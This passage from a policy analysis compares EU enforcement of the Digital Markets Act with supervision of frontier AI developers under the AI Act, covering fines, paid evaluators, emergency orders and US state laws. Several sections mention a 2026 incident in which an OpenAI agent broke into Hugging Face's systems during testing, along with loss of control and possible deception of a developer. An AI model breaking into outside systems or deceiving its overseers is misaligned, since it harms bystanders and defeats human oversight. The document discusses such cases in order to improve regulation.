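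Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned against devoting all enforcement effort to cybersecurity and loss of control because those were in the headlines. The AI Act also covers harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which may never cause a single dramatic incident. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, worried that the US government would treat enforcement as an attack on American business. Trump had threatened the EU over the Google fines days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect.

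Events since then support the letter's position on information requests. The Commission had been in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, yet it reportedly found the documents they had provided voluntarily inadequate. Many companies had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Office had little to gain from waiting longer, since a formal request takes little effort and a misleading answer to one can lead to a fine.

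The argument for early fines is weaker. A fine over the Hugging Face attack would depend on an unsettled reading of the testing exemption, so the Office would be defending its first decision in court with one of the weakest cases available. It could resolve one problem much sooner by publishing examples of what counts as a serious incident. With such examples, OpenAI would have known whether it had to report the RubyGems episode, and the Office would have a better case against any provider that failed to report a similar one.

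The Office has followed a middle course. It kept talking to providers but also sent formal requests about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics were still faulting the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October.

### The first four months of the two laws

The Commission began enforcing the DMA much more aggressively than the AI Act. It opened five non-compliance cases 18 days after the gatekeepers' duties took effect and a sixth in June 2024.

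| | DMA | AI Act, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the four months | 7 March 2024, when gatekeepers' duties began | 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers began |
| First formal step | Five non-compliance cases, after 18 days | Information requests, after 22 days |
| Non-compliance cases opened | Six | None |
| Preliminary findings | Against Apple and Meta | None |
| Position at the end | Investigations of Apple, Alphabet and Meta | Officials assessing replies; proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned |

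The AI Office had some advantages that should have made it faster. The duties it enforces had applied for a year before August 2026, whereas the first gatekeepers had six months between designation and having to comply. It had also spent that year in talks with most of the main providers.

The DMA team could see much of the evidence it needed in Apple's contracts and on Meta users' screens, so it could open a case and ask for the missing details afterwards. To decide whether OpenAI had assessed its risks properly, the AI Office first needed internal records of a test that nobody outside the company had watched. The DMA team could also draw on years of competition cases against some of the same companies, while the AI Office had no earlier cases.

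Opening cases quickly did not make companies comply quickly. Apple took until October 2026 to introduce terms that the Commission welcomed, and the Google cases lasted almost 28 months. Two cases opened in January 2027 with good evidence could therefore bring about compliance sooner than a larger number opened in August 2026 on newspaper reports.

The AI Office has less time than the Commission had when it investigated Apple, whose payment terms were still in force when the investigation ended. By January, six months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI releases new models every few months. If officials ask only how OpenAI tested the two models involved, they may end up with a detailed account of procedures the company no longer uses. They would learn more by also asking how it tests the models it is preparing now.

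## How frontier AI developers differ from platform gatekeepers

Hidden evidence is one of several reasons why AI developers are harder to supervise than platforms. A frontier developer can cause sudden harm to people who have never used its products, and it replaces those products every few months. Some developers also publish models that nobody can withdraw. But AI developers and platforms both know far more about their products than any regulator does, and several companies are both.

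### Harm that an order can reverse

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, and the ban took effect on 15 January 2026. Meta later offered to let rivals back in for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for them to pay and stay in business. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* (2026). Meta only had to return to what it had done until January, so it did not have to build anything new.

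The Commission used competition law for this order, but the harm was typical of DMA cases. It grew day by day, so if the regulator acts a year late, the harm lasts a year longer. The victims were businesses that could say exactly what they had lost. A developer whose assistant was shut out for almost five months has lost users and perhaps investors, but it can return the assistant to WhatsApp and sue for damages.

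A model that gives someone real help with a biological weapon could do all its damage in one incident, to people with no connection to the developer. Hugging Face was similarly a bystander in July 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems during a test. Hugging Face could repair those systems, but nobody can take back a released pathogen or stolen model weights.

A fine after such an event would punish the developer and might deter others, but it would not help the victims. The AI Office therefore has to act on the probability of harm, before anyone is hurt, and it will sometimes restrict a model that would have done no harm. For violations that do harm gradually, a late order still helps. A developer that publishes no summary of its training data, for example, harms copyright holders a little every day, much as Apple's fees harmed app developers.

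### Who would notice a breach

AI companies complain readily when they are the ones losing money. Half of the complainants in the WhatsApp case are American AI companies, and the breach was easy for them to notice because their assistants stopped working on WhatsApp.

Frontier AI developers have much less reason to report a competitor's careless model testing than a platform gatekeeper's rivals have to report its violations. A company that spends heavily on safety might resent a rival that doesn't, but it cannot see the rival's tests and may not want officials to look closely at its own. The others who could report careless testing are employees, outside evaluators and, after an accident, the victims. Employees know the most, but they risk losing their jobs and often valuable shares.

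Evaluators often depend on the developer for access and sometimes for income. When the European Commission judges the independence of an expert who tests models on its behalf, its procedural rules of July 2026 require it to consider any contract the expert has had with the provider concerned, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but applying it strictly could rule out many of the people who know the models best.

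National authorities can help supervise chatbots and other AI systems. Under *Article 75*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, an authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to look into a system the Office supervises. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act. This procedure does not cover the underlying model.

### A lasting service and a series of models

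Google Search and the App Store have existed for well over a decade. Officials who learn how such a service works in one case can use that knowledge in the next, and a redesign does not cancel the gatekeeper's designation. Frontier AI models can be replaced within months, so an evaluation finished in spring may describe a model that few people still use by autumn.

However, retiring a model does not protect its developer from a fine. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can impose one up to five years after the conduct. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. Officials could still examine the old model if the developer has kept its weights and test records.

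Models that never reach the market are harder to supervise. An unreleased design for Google's results page cannot push a hotel site down the rankings, but an unreleased model can do damage during testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, even though they can harm third parties at that stage.

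*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised a related problem. The Act's rules are about "models", but agents and other systems built from models may become the more important source of risk. In the Hugging Face case, one agent ran on two models, only one of which was on the market.

### Where the evidence is

The DMA team could read Apple's terms and Meta's consent screens without the companies' help, but nearly all the useful evidence about AI models, as with Google's ranking algorithm, is inside the company. The procedural rules allow the Commission to ask for access to the computers that run a model, and for the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a provider cannot nominally comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. These powers are more intrusive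 than any the Commission needed to examine Apple's fee schedule, and using them requires specialists.

Testing can show that a model helps people write malicious code today, but not what the developer's managers knew when they released it. To establish what they knew, the AI Office needs emails and test reports, but it has no power to search the company's offices for them in a case about a model.

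### How many companies, and how rich

The Commission has designated seven gatekeepers. The number of companies offering general-purpose models in the EU is less clear, but in August the AI Office sent questions about training data to more than 30 of them.

Only a handful of companies build models that could cause a catastrophe. Caputo argues that regulators have implicitly relied on this, since they can monitor a few known developers and decide that each new model is covered. He expected this approach to become harder as larger training runs stopped producing gains and more companies found other ways to reach the frontier. Larger training runs still produce gains, so a handful of companies still lead. But membership of this group is less stable than gatekeeper status, because a well-funded newcomer can join it with one training run, even if it has no customers.

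Developers also differ greatly in their finances. Alphabet's turnover in 2025 was just over $400 billion. OpenAI's turnover was $13.07 billion, with costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* first reported these figures from audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified.

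### The maximum fine for three developers

The 3% ceiling in Article 101 applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, so the ceiling for a fine imposed in 2026 depends on 2025 turnover. The fixed alternative of €15 million matters here only for the small developer.

| Developer | Turnover in 2025 | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Roughly equal to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion | $392 million | $392 million | Four days of its 2025 spending |
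| Alphabet | Just over $400 billion | Just over $12 billion | Just over $12 billion | 11 days of its sales |
| Hypothetical small developer | €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 18 months of its sales |

The Alphabet figure applies only if the whole group's turnover counts. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so a large group might argue that the Commission should use one subsidiary's turnover instead.

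News reports often give a company's annualised revenue, which is usually one recent month multiplied by 12. For OpenAI that figure was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Using it would put the maximum fine at $642 million, almost two thirds too high. The year also matters. OpenAI's turnover was only $3.7 billion in 2024, so its maximum rose from $111 million to $392 million in a year. A fine in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026, so a slow investigation raises the maximum for a company growing this fast.

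The Commission's fines in DMA cases have been far below the maximum. Google's fines in July came to about 0.25% of Alphabet's turnover. A fine at the same rate would cost OpenAI about $33 million, the amount it spent every eight or nine hours in 2025.

OpenAI's losses make it hard to predict how much a fine would deter the company, though they do not lower the maximum fine. Investors who covered an operating loss of almost $21 billion could also cover a $392 million fine. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when the accounts leaked, and a published finding that it had mishandled a catastrophic risk might frighten investors more than the fine itself.

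For most other breaches of the AI Act, fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* describes a plan to extend reduced fines to companies with fewer than 750 staff and turnover of up to €150 million. Article 101 has no exception for small companies, so the small developer in the table risks €300,000 for most breaches involving a chatbot but €15 million for a breach involving the model the chatbot runs on.

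The fixed sum lets the European Commission fine a start-up that has raised billions but has no sales, for which a fine of 3% of sales would be zero. It would ruin an ordinary small company, but Article 101 requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate. The Commission must also take into account commitments that a provider made under the Code of Practice, so signing the Code may reduce a fine.

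### Models that cannot be recalled

If the European Commission asks a developer to withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off. But some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and each copy of such an open-weight model works without the developer's help.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The following month, the American company Perplexity released an altered version that answered political questions the original avoided. Perplexity's purpose was harmless, but others can use similar methods to remove a model's safeguards, and DeepSeek could not have recalled R1.

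Gatekeepers keep control of their services. Apple could change its terms for every EU developer on 1 October 2026, and it can change them again if the Commission finds them unlawful. An AI provider that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so the Commission has to act before publication. Providers must notify the Commission of very large training runs, which may leave time for an interim order keeping the model off the market. But an order limited to the EU would achieve little if the provider published the weights elsewhere and people brought copies to Europe.

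### Leaving Europe, or launching late

Apple kept Siri AI off European iPhones in 2026 but continued to sell the phones there. A gatekeeper can withhold a feature fairly easily, but leaving the EU would mean abandoning millions of users and the businesses that depend on its platform. By contrast, an AI developer that sells access over the internet can block users across a whole continent by changing its settings.

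A developer that left the EU would still give up a great deal of business. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users there, more than three times the DMA's threshold for end users. For a developer with turnover above €500 million, Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. If the developer earns more than 3% of its turnover in the EU, leaving would cost it more revenue in the first year than the maximum fine. The fine would therefore be a poor reason to leave, although a developer might also weigh the cost of complying.

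Delaying a European launch is a more credible threat than leaving the market because it costs the developer much less. The developer can launch its new model elsewhere and keep selling the old one in Europe. European companies would complain that they were falling behind their competitors, and some would blame the Commission. Delay also weakens the AI Act's strongest remedy, an order to keep a model off the EU market, because a developer that has already decided to hold a model back has little to fear from such an order.

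### Companies that are both

At least four of the seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) also develop general-purpose AI models. In December 2025, the DMA High-Level Group, a committee of EU digital regulators, pointed out in its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* that these models increasingly run inside services the Commission already regulates.

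Google's AI Overviews show how the DMA and the AI Act overlap. Under the DMA, the Commission can examine whether the summaries favour Google's own services. The AI Office supervises both the Gemini model behind them and the AI system built into Google Search. Google therefore deals with two Commission teams about the same feature. The High-Level Group wants closer cooperation between regulators in such cases, and companies would probably welcome less duplication.

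OpenAI, meanwhile, is becoming more like the platforms. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits. The designation did not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, because the DMA is a separate law with its own test.

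Many AI developers also depend on gatekeepers for computing power. In June 2026 the Commission sent Amazon and Microsoft preliminary findings on whether their cloud services should fall under the DMA. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reported that officials planned to designate both in November, though the date could slip. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change* relayed a Reuters report that a decision was expected within weeks. Together, the two companies have about 55% of the European cloud market. Designation could make it easier for AI developers that rent computing power from them to switch providers.

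### How far the DMA covers AI services

In its April 2026 review, the European Commission took the DMA's existing duties to cover AI that a gatekeeper puts into a designated service. Microsoft, for example, has let users assign the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to another company's assistant. A chatbot from a company that is not a gatekeeper, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is outside the law unless the Commission designates it.

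One option is to designate a chatbot as a virtual assistant. The DMA defines this as software that handles requests and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". The law firm Hausfeld notes in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that legislators had Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri in mind, so a chatbot that only writes answers may not qualify. That objection weakens as chatbots learn to book, buy and send things through other companies' services. By April no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

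ChatGPT might also count as a search engine, since the DMA defines search engines in almost the same words as the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT has enough users, but the DMA's gatekeeper presumption requires high user numbers for three years in a row, and OpenAI only introduced the current search function in late 2024. Some respondents to the review wanted a shorter period because AI services grow quickly. The Commission kept the three-year requirement, noting that it can designate a company without the presumption. It has never used its power to impose only some of the DMA's duties on a company that is about to become entrenched.

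The third possibility is to add AI services to the DMA's list, which would require new legislation. The Commission promised to assess "as a matter of priority" whether it needs a market investigation into this. Hirst (2026) reported in *AI chatbots, Google's AI overviews are on the radar* that the Commission was considering new duties designed for chatbots. Many respondents preferred strict enforcement of the existing rules, and a large number wanted the law extended. A smaller group, including gatekeepers, warned against acting too early in a competitive sector.

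The Commission has often preferred competition law for AI. It used competition law against Meta over WhatsApp, and in December 2025 it opened a competition case on Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Ribera said that parts of the Google case could have worked under the DMA but that competition law was "much more effective". Hausfeld thinks the Commission should test the DMA more boldly. A month after the WhatsApp order, the Commission did use the DMA to open Android to rival assistants. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* examines the two actions for signs of a wider strategy.

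### The case for listing generative AI

Within months of ChatGPT's launch, Yasar, Chong and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* that generative AI should be added to the Act's list of core platform services. They argued that computing power, an early start and data from existing products already gave a few companies advantages that newcomers would struggle to match. More users also produce more feedback, which improves the product and attracts still more users.

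Under their proposal, a designated AI company could not use data from businesses that build on its model to compete with them, or force them to use its payment service. The group wanted these rules in place before the leading companies became entrenched, because it may be too late to restore competition afterwards.

Events since then only partly support the argument. Yasar and colleagues named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the leading companies. Anthropic was not among them, yet its annualised revenue had reached roughly $9 billion by early 2026, according to RTÉ. An early start was evidently less decisive than it looked in 2023. The point about computing power has held up better, because a newcomer now needs billions of dollars and often rents its computers from a gatekeeper.

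The DMA addresses market power, not safety. If the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DMA, OpenAI would have to treat its business customers more fairly and let users take their data elsewhere, but the DMA would not require it to test whether its models help people build weapons. A developer's market power also does not determine whether its models are safe, since even a small company can build a dangerous one.

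The two aims can conflict, because the DMA is meant to help more companies compete, while the AI Office's work is easier if only a few can build the most capable models. Some respondents to the Commission's AI consultation suggested that companies should have to share their models' parameters, including the weights. Sharing them would make it harder to meet the AI Act's duty to protect models with systemic risk from theft, because thieves could steal the parameters from any company that received a copy.

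## Which enforcement features carry over to AI supervision

The DMA's duties are about market power, but a regulator concerned with safety could use most of the DMA's enforcement methods. Of the ten features in the table, three carry over as they are, six need changes, and one, public workshops, does not suit safety questions.

| DMA feature | Carries over? | Version for frontier AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
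| Single central enforcer | Yes | The AI Office, as now |
| Short list of supervised companies | If changed | List developers by computation or spending, and include models they use only in-house |
| Compliance reports with public summaries | If changed | Outside evaluators check the full report; the developer justifies every redaction |
| Internal compliance officer | Yes | The same post, added to the AI Act |
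| Public workshops | No, for safety | Closed sessions with vetted specialists |
| Regulatory dialogue | If changed | A written record and a fixed end date |
| Company-specific instructions with deadlines | If changed | Instructions on testing within weeks, with temporary restrictions where needed |
| Turnover-based fines | If changed | A ceiling based on turnover or spending, whichever is higher |
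| Periodic penalty payments | Yes | Extended to models, for breaches that are easy to verify |
| Express ban on circumvention | If changed | Specific rules on successor models, affiliates and in-house use, with a general ban behind them |

These conclusions are inferences from the DMA cases. Yasar and colleagues and the law firm Hausfeld have applied the DMA to AI, but they focused on competition. Tzanaki and Nowag compare the DMA with older competition law. The main proposals for supervising frontier developers are based on the nature of the risks or on general theories of regulation.

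### One regulator and a list of developers

A central enforcer suits AI models even better than it suits platforms, because few people can test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. If 27 national authorities competed to hire these people, most would end up with none. A central enforcer also spares companies conflicting decisions. Tzanaki and Nowag note that under the DMA, national authorities may not take decisions that contradict the Commission's.

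In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues against a central government regulator on practical and political grounds, and doubts that traditional regulation can adapt fast enough. The Google cases give that argument some support because they were slow and ended during trade talks. But a national authority would face the same American pressure with a smaller staff.

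The DMA applies to a list of companies, while the AI Act's extra duties depend on the individual model. Ball thinks the company is the better unit to supervise, because developers adjust their models almost weekly and a fixed threshold comes to cover smaller firms as the technology advances. Supervising the company would also cover its security, its internal procedures and the models it never releases. The attack on Hugging Face supports supervising the company, since one of the two models involved was not on the market.

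The DMA's measures of size would still be the wrong ones, because a developer can be dangerous before it has customers. Three American texts handle this differently:

- **New York's RAISE Act:** The full duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.
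- **The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives:** It uses the same computation threshold. Its "large" developers also need revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, measured over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).
- **Anthropic's June 2026 proposal:** The rules would cover developers that used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development, as Quartz (2026) reported.

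Only Anthropic's test would fully cover a start-up that has spent $2 billion on one very large model and sold nothing. The other two would impose only basic duties on it, such as reporting serious incidents, and New York's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A European list should therefore have no minimum turnover. Any list will miss a cheap model that turns out to be dangerous, so the Commission should keep its power to designate a model below the threshold.

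### Reports, compliance officers and workshops

Gatekeepers' compliance reports drew complaints that they were self-serving and heavily redacted, and AI developers have already produced similar documents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) observes that xAI complied with a bare document describing its practices in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

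California and New York can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. The AI Office should therefore require each framework to state, at a minimum, which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, under what conditions, and which results would delay a release. An outside evaluator would check the full report against the company's records, and the developer would publish a summary with the evaluator's conclusions.

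New York's rules on redaction are worth copying. A developer must describe and justify what it removes, as far as security allows, and keep the complete version for five years. Details that would help attackers have to stay secret, but a summary can disclose that a safeguard failed a test, and when the developer fixed it, without describing the attack.

The internal compliance officer is the easiest feature to transfer. Under the DMA, this is an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and whose name the Commission knows. Tzanaki and Nowag describe the arrangement as a "self-funded private monitor". The AI Act does not require model providers to have one. A compliance officer at an AI developer could decide whether to report an episode like the one at RubyGems without answering to the team that caused it.

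A compliance officer cannot overrule determined management. Apple, Meta and Google were all required to have one when the Commission found them in breach. But the post gives officials a reliable contact and makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance, which justifies the cost of a few salaries.

Public workshops worked, to the extent they did, because app developers and rivals knew the products well enough to ask pointed questions. Few outsiders know a developer's safety tests that well, and the most useful questions about biological weapons or model theft should not be answered in public. Closed sessions with vetted specialists would be more productive, though they would exclude civil society. The AI Office could hold public sessions on training data, where copyright holders have a direct interest and the answers are not dangerous.

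### Paid evaluators in place of rivals

Rivals look for DMA breaches at their own expense. Since AI developers cannot see one another's tests, somebody has to pay for the search.

California has begun to build a profession of AI auditors through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the state could not expect the industry to assess itself, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Auditors must register from 2029, although Newsom has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. But neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation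 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Illinois requires audits, and the developer pays the auditor. Bullock expects a race to the bottom in which auditors win business by giving developers as little trouble as possible. The FRONTIER Act would counter this by licensing evaluators and giving them access to unredacted records at any time, though the largest developers would still hire their own evaluators.

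The EU could have developers pay into a fund for evaluators, with the AI Office selecting the evaluators and moving them to a different company every two years. New York already plans to charge large developers a share of its supervisory office's costs. The evaluators would work inside the company, see test results when employees do, and send their findings to the developer and the Office on the same day. If a team of 20 cost €10 million a year, that would be about as much as OpenAI spent every three hours in 2025.

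Audit findings also need to have consequences. Bullock criticised an earlier draft of the federal bill because it would have let a developer hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the recommendations. In Europe, a developer might get 14 days to fix or contest a serious finding, after which the Office would have to decide whether to act. Article 92 of the AI Act provides for evaluations in particular cases, so a permanent arrangement would probably need new legislation.

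Every evaluator with access to a model's weights is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe, so evaluators should work on the developer's own computers and take no copies. It is also unclear whether there are enough qualified people who do not already work for a developer. The Commission never required audits of gatekeepers' compliance measures, so the DMA's record shows only how enforcement works without paid evaluators.

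### Dialogue, instructions and temporary restrictions

Regulatory dialogue is worth keeping because the developer's engineers understand the problem best. But under the DMA, talks could go on for years while outsiders had no record of what each side wanted. For AI, each round of talks could begin with a written question and end on a set date, perhaps 30 days later. If the developer had not made a measurable commitment by then, the AI Office would take a formal step. The AI Act already allows the Commission to make some commitments binding.

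A written record may make engineers more guarded. The Office could reduce that risk by recording only requests and promises, not the technical discussion of weaknesses.

The Commission took six months to write its instructions to Apple and Google, and a developer may release two new models in that time. A procedure of about 60 days would be realistic if the instructions covered testing rather than results. The Office would specify which tests to run, how much access evaluators get and when the findings are due, and would revise these requirements for each major model. Officials may still choose poor tests, and a developer that passes them could feel entitled to release its model.

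Some models may be too dangerous to leave in use for 60 days. The FRONTIER Act contains a useful design for such cases, set out in the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan:

1. On a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
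2. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. Renewing it would take a fresh finding.
3. Each order would list the conditions for lifting it.
4. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The Commission can already order interim measures, but under procedural rules that a provider might challenge. The EU could write the power into the AI Act itself, with expiry dates and exit conditions like these. A mistaken order would be expensive for a developer that releases a model every three months, since 45 days is half the time between releases. Without an expiry date, the order could stay in force until a court ruled.

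### Fines, daily penalties and evasion

The AI Act already has turnover-based fines, but turnover is a poor measure of a company's size when it spends far more than it earns. If the ceiling were 3% of turnover or 3% of annual spending, whichever was higher, OpenAI's maximum for 2025 would rise from $392 million to about $1 billion. One drawback is that spending on safety would also raise the ceiling. A higher ceiling also matters little if the Commission sets fines far below it. Its DMA fines cost Apple, Meta and Google no more than about 0.25% of a year's turnover each.

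New York's penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2025, OpenAI took about 15 minutes on average to spend $1 million and about 46 minutes to spend $3 million.

Periodic penalty payments carry over unchanged, although the EU would have to amend the AI Act to apply them to models. The DMA caps these payments at 5% of average daily turnover, so OpenAI would have owed up to $1.8 million a day based on its 2025 turnover. The FRONTIER Act sets its caps in dollars instead, at $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for disobeying an emergency order.

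The Commission does not appear to have imposed a daily penalty on any gatekeeper, even though Apple kept disputed terms in place for over a year, so developers may not take the threat of one seriously. Daily penalties also work only if everyone can tell when the breach ends. A developer ordered to "reduce the risk" could claim at any point that it had done so. The AI Office should reserve daily penalties for failures it can verify, such as withholding test results, refusing entry to evaluators or leaving a restricted model switched on.

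The DMA's general ban on circumvention has been less useful than it sounds. In the App Store case, the Commission relied on the steering duty itself, and its power to fine does not list the ban. AI developers need more specific rules:

- An order about one model should also cover a successor with the same weakness.
- The count of training computation should include later modifications, as it does in New York.
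- Affiliated companies should count as one developer, so that nobody can split a training budget to stay off the list.
- A model should not escape supervision because the company uses it only in-house.

Specific rules always leave gaps, so a general ban is still worth having as a backstop. Unlike under the DMA, breaching the ban should be enough on its own to justify a fine. Companies would object that they cannot know in advance what such a ban forbids. The Commission could partly address this by publishing examples and warning a company before its first fine.

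### Principles, auditors or early enforcement

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. Meanwhile, regulators and outsiders would closely watch how developers comply, and the government would quickly build its own expertise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a similarly flexible, principles-based regulator for the UK.

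Schuett and colleagues base their advice on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but do not share the public's incentives. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but are better at judging what a company has done, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

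The DMA record supports starting with general principles and turning them into specific rules later. Apple's interoperability duty began as a general standard, and a year later the Commission specified what it required. The record gives less support to the idea that specific rules are easier to enforce, since Apple contested the words "free of charge" for a long time. Specific rules save less enforcement effort when a company earns a great deal by contesting them.

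Ball would instead have the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

Gatekeepers' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that AI developers would volunteer for evaluation. Gatekeepers complained that the DMA was unclear, yet none had asked for a specification decision by the spring of 2026. Protection from lawsuits is a much better reward than clarity, so some developers would probably join. But developers with the weakest safeguards may be the least likely to join, because they would have the most to change. That is a reason to make evaluation compulsory for the largest developers.

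People in Europe have disagreed over whether the AI Office should begin with dialogue or with early penalties. The DMA cases suggest a middle course. Meta made its biggest change four months after preliminary findings, and Google offered most of its changes while it expected a fine. Both acted when a formal decision was approaching. The Office could therefore open cases early, set out its preliminary view within a few months and take longer to decide on the fine.

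The order of steps matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for presenting a sequence of obligations as a list, without stating the prerequisites for its risk evaluations and outside audits. The same applies in Europe, where evaluators can hardly declare a safeguard inadequate until the Office has decided what counts as adequate.

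### Regulating companies at home

California and the US federal government are the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Neither faces the threat of American tariffs, and a developer cannot avoid their rules by delaying a European launch. A home regulator can also reach offices, employees and unreleased models more easily than the AI Office can.

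California's SB 53 lets companies and the public report incidents to the state's emergency services office, protects whistleblowers and allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties (Governor of California, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

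Under the New York law, large developers will normally send that office a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. But losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, unless the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

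Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's rules on 18 September. Experts were to advise within two months on placing evaluators inside laboratories, requiring an emergency shutoff that outsiders regularly verify, and counting incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

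A regulator does not gain expertise just by being in the same country as the developers it supervises. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator in New York can supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as a federal department could. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, is based in London, but Ritchie and colleagues say the UK lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

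Domestic politics can also distort enforcement. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from an advanced Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Bullock criticises the use of a power that was not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

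Informal talks can be as opaque in Washington as in Brussels. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the White House described a voluntary AI security framework to a handful of companies without publishing the details, and that more than two dozen safety advocates asked for the framework's release.

In October 2026 The Next Web and other outlets reported that Anthropic had been circulating a federal bill in Congress with its own version of emergency powers. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could block a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than 50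 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage.

The draft bill let developers pay their evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. It had no common licensing standard for evaluators, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

The harm threshold that many critics attacked in Anthropic's draft has nearly the same figures in the FRONTIER Act. The more important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act first and the developer object afterward, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves the model in use until a judge agrees to stop it.

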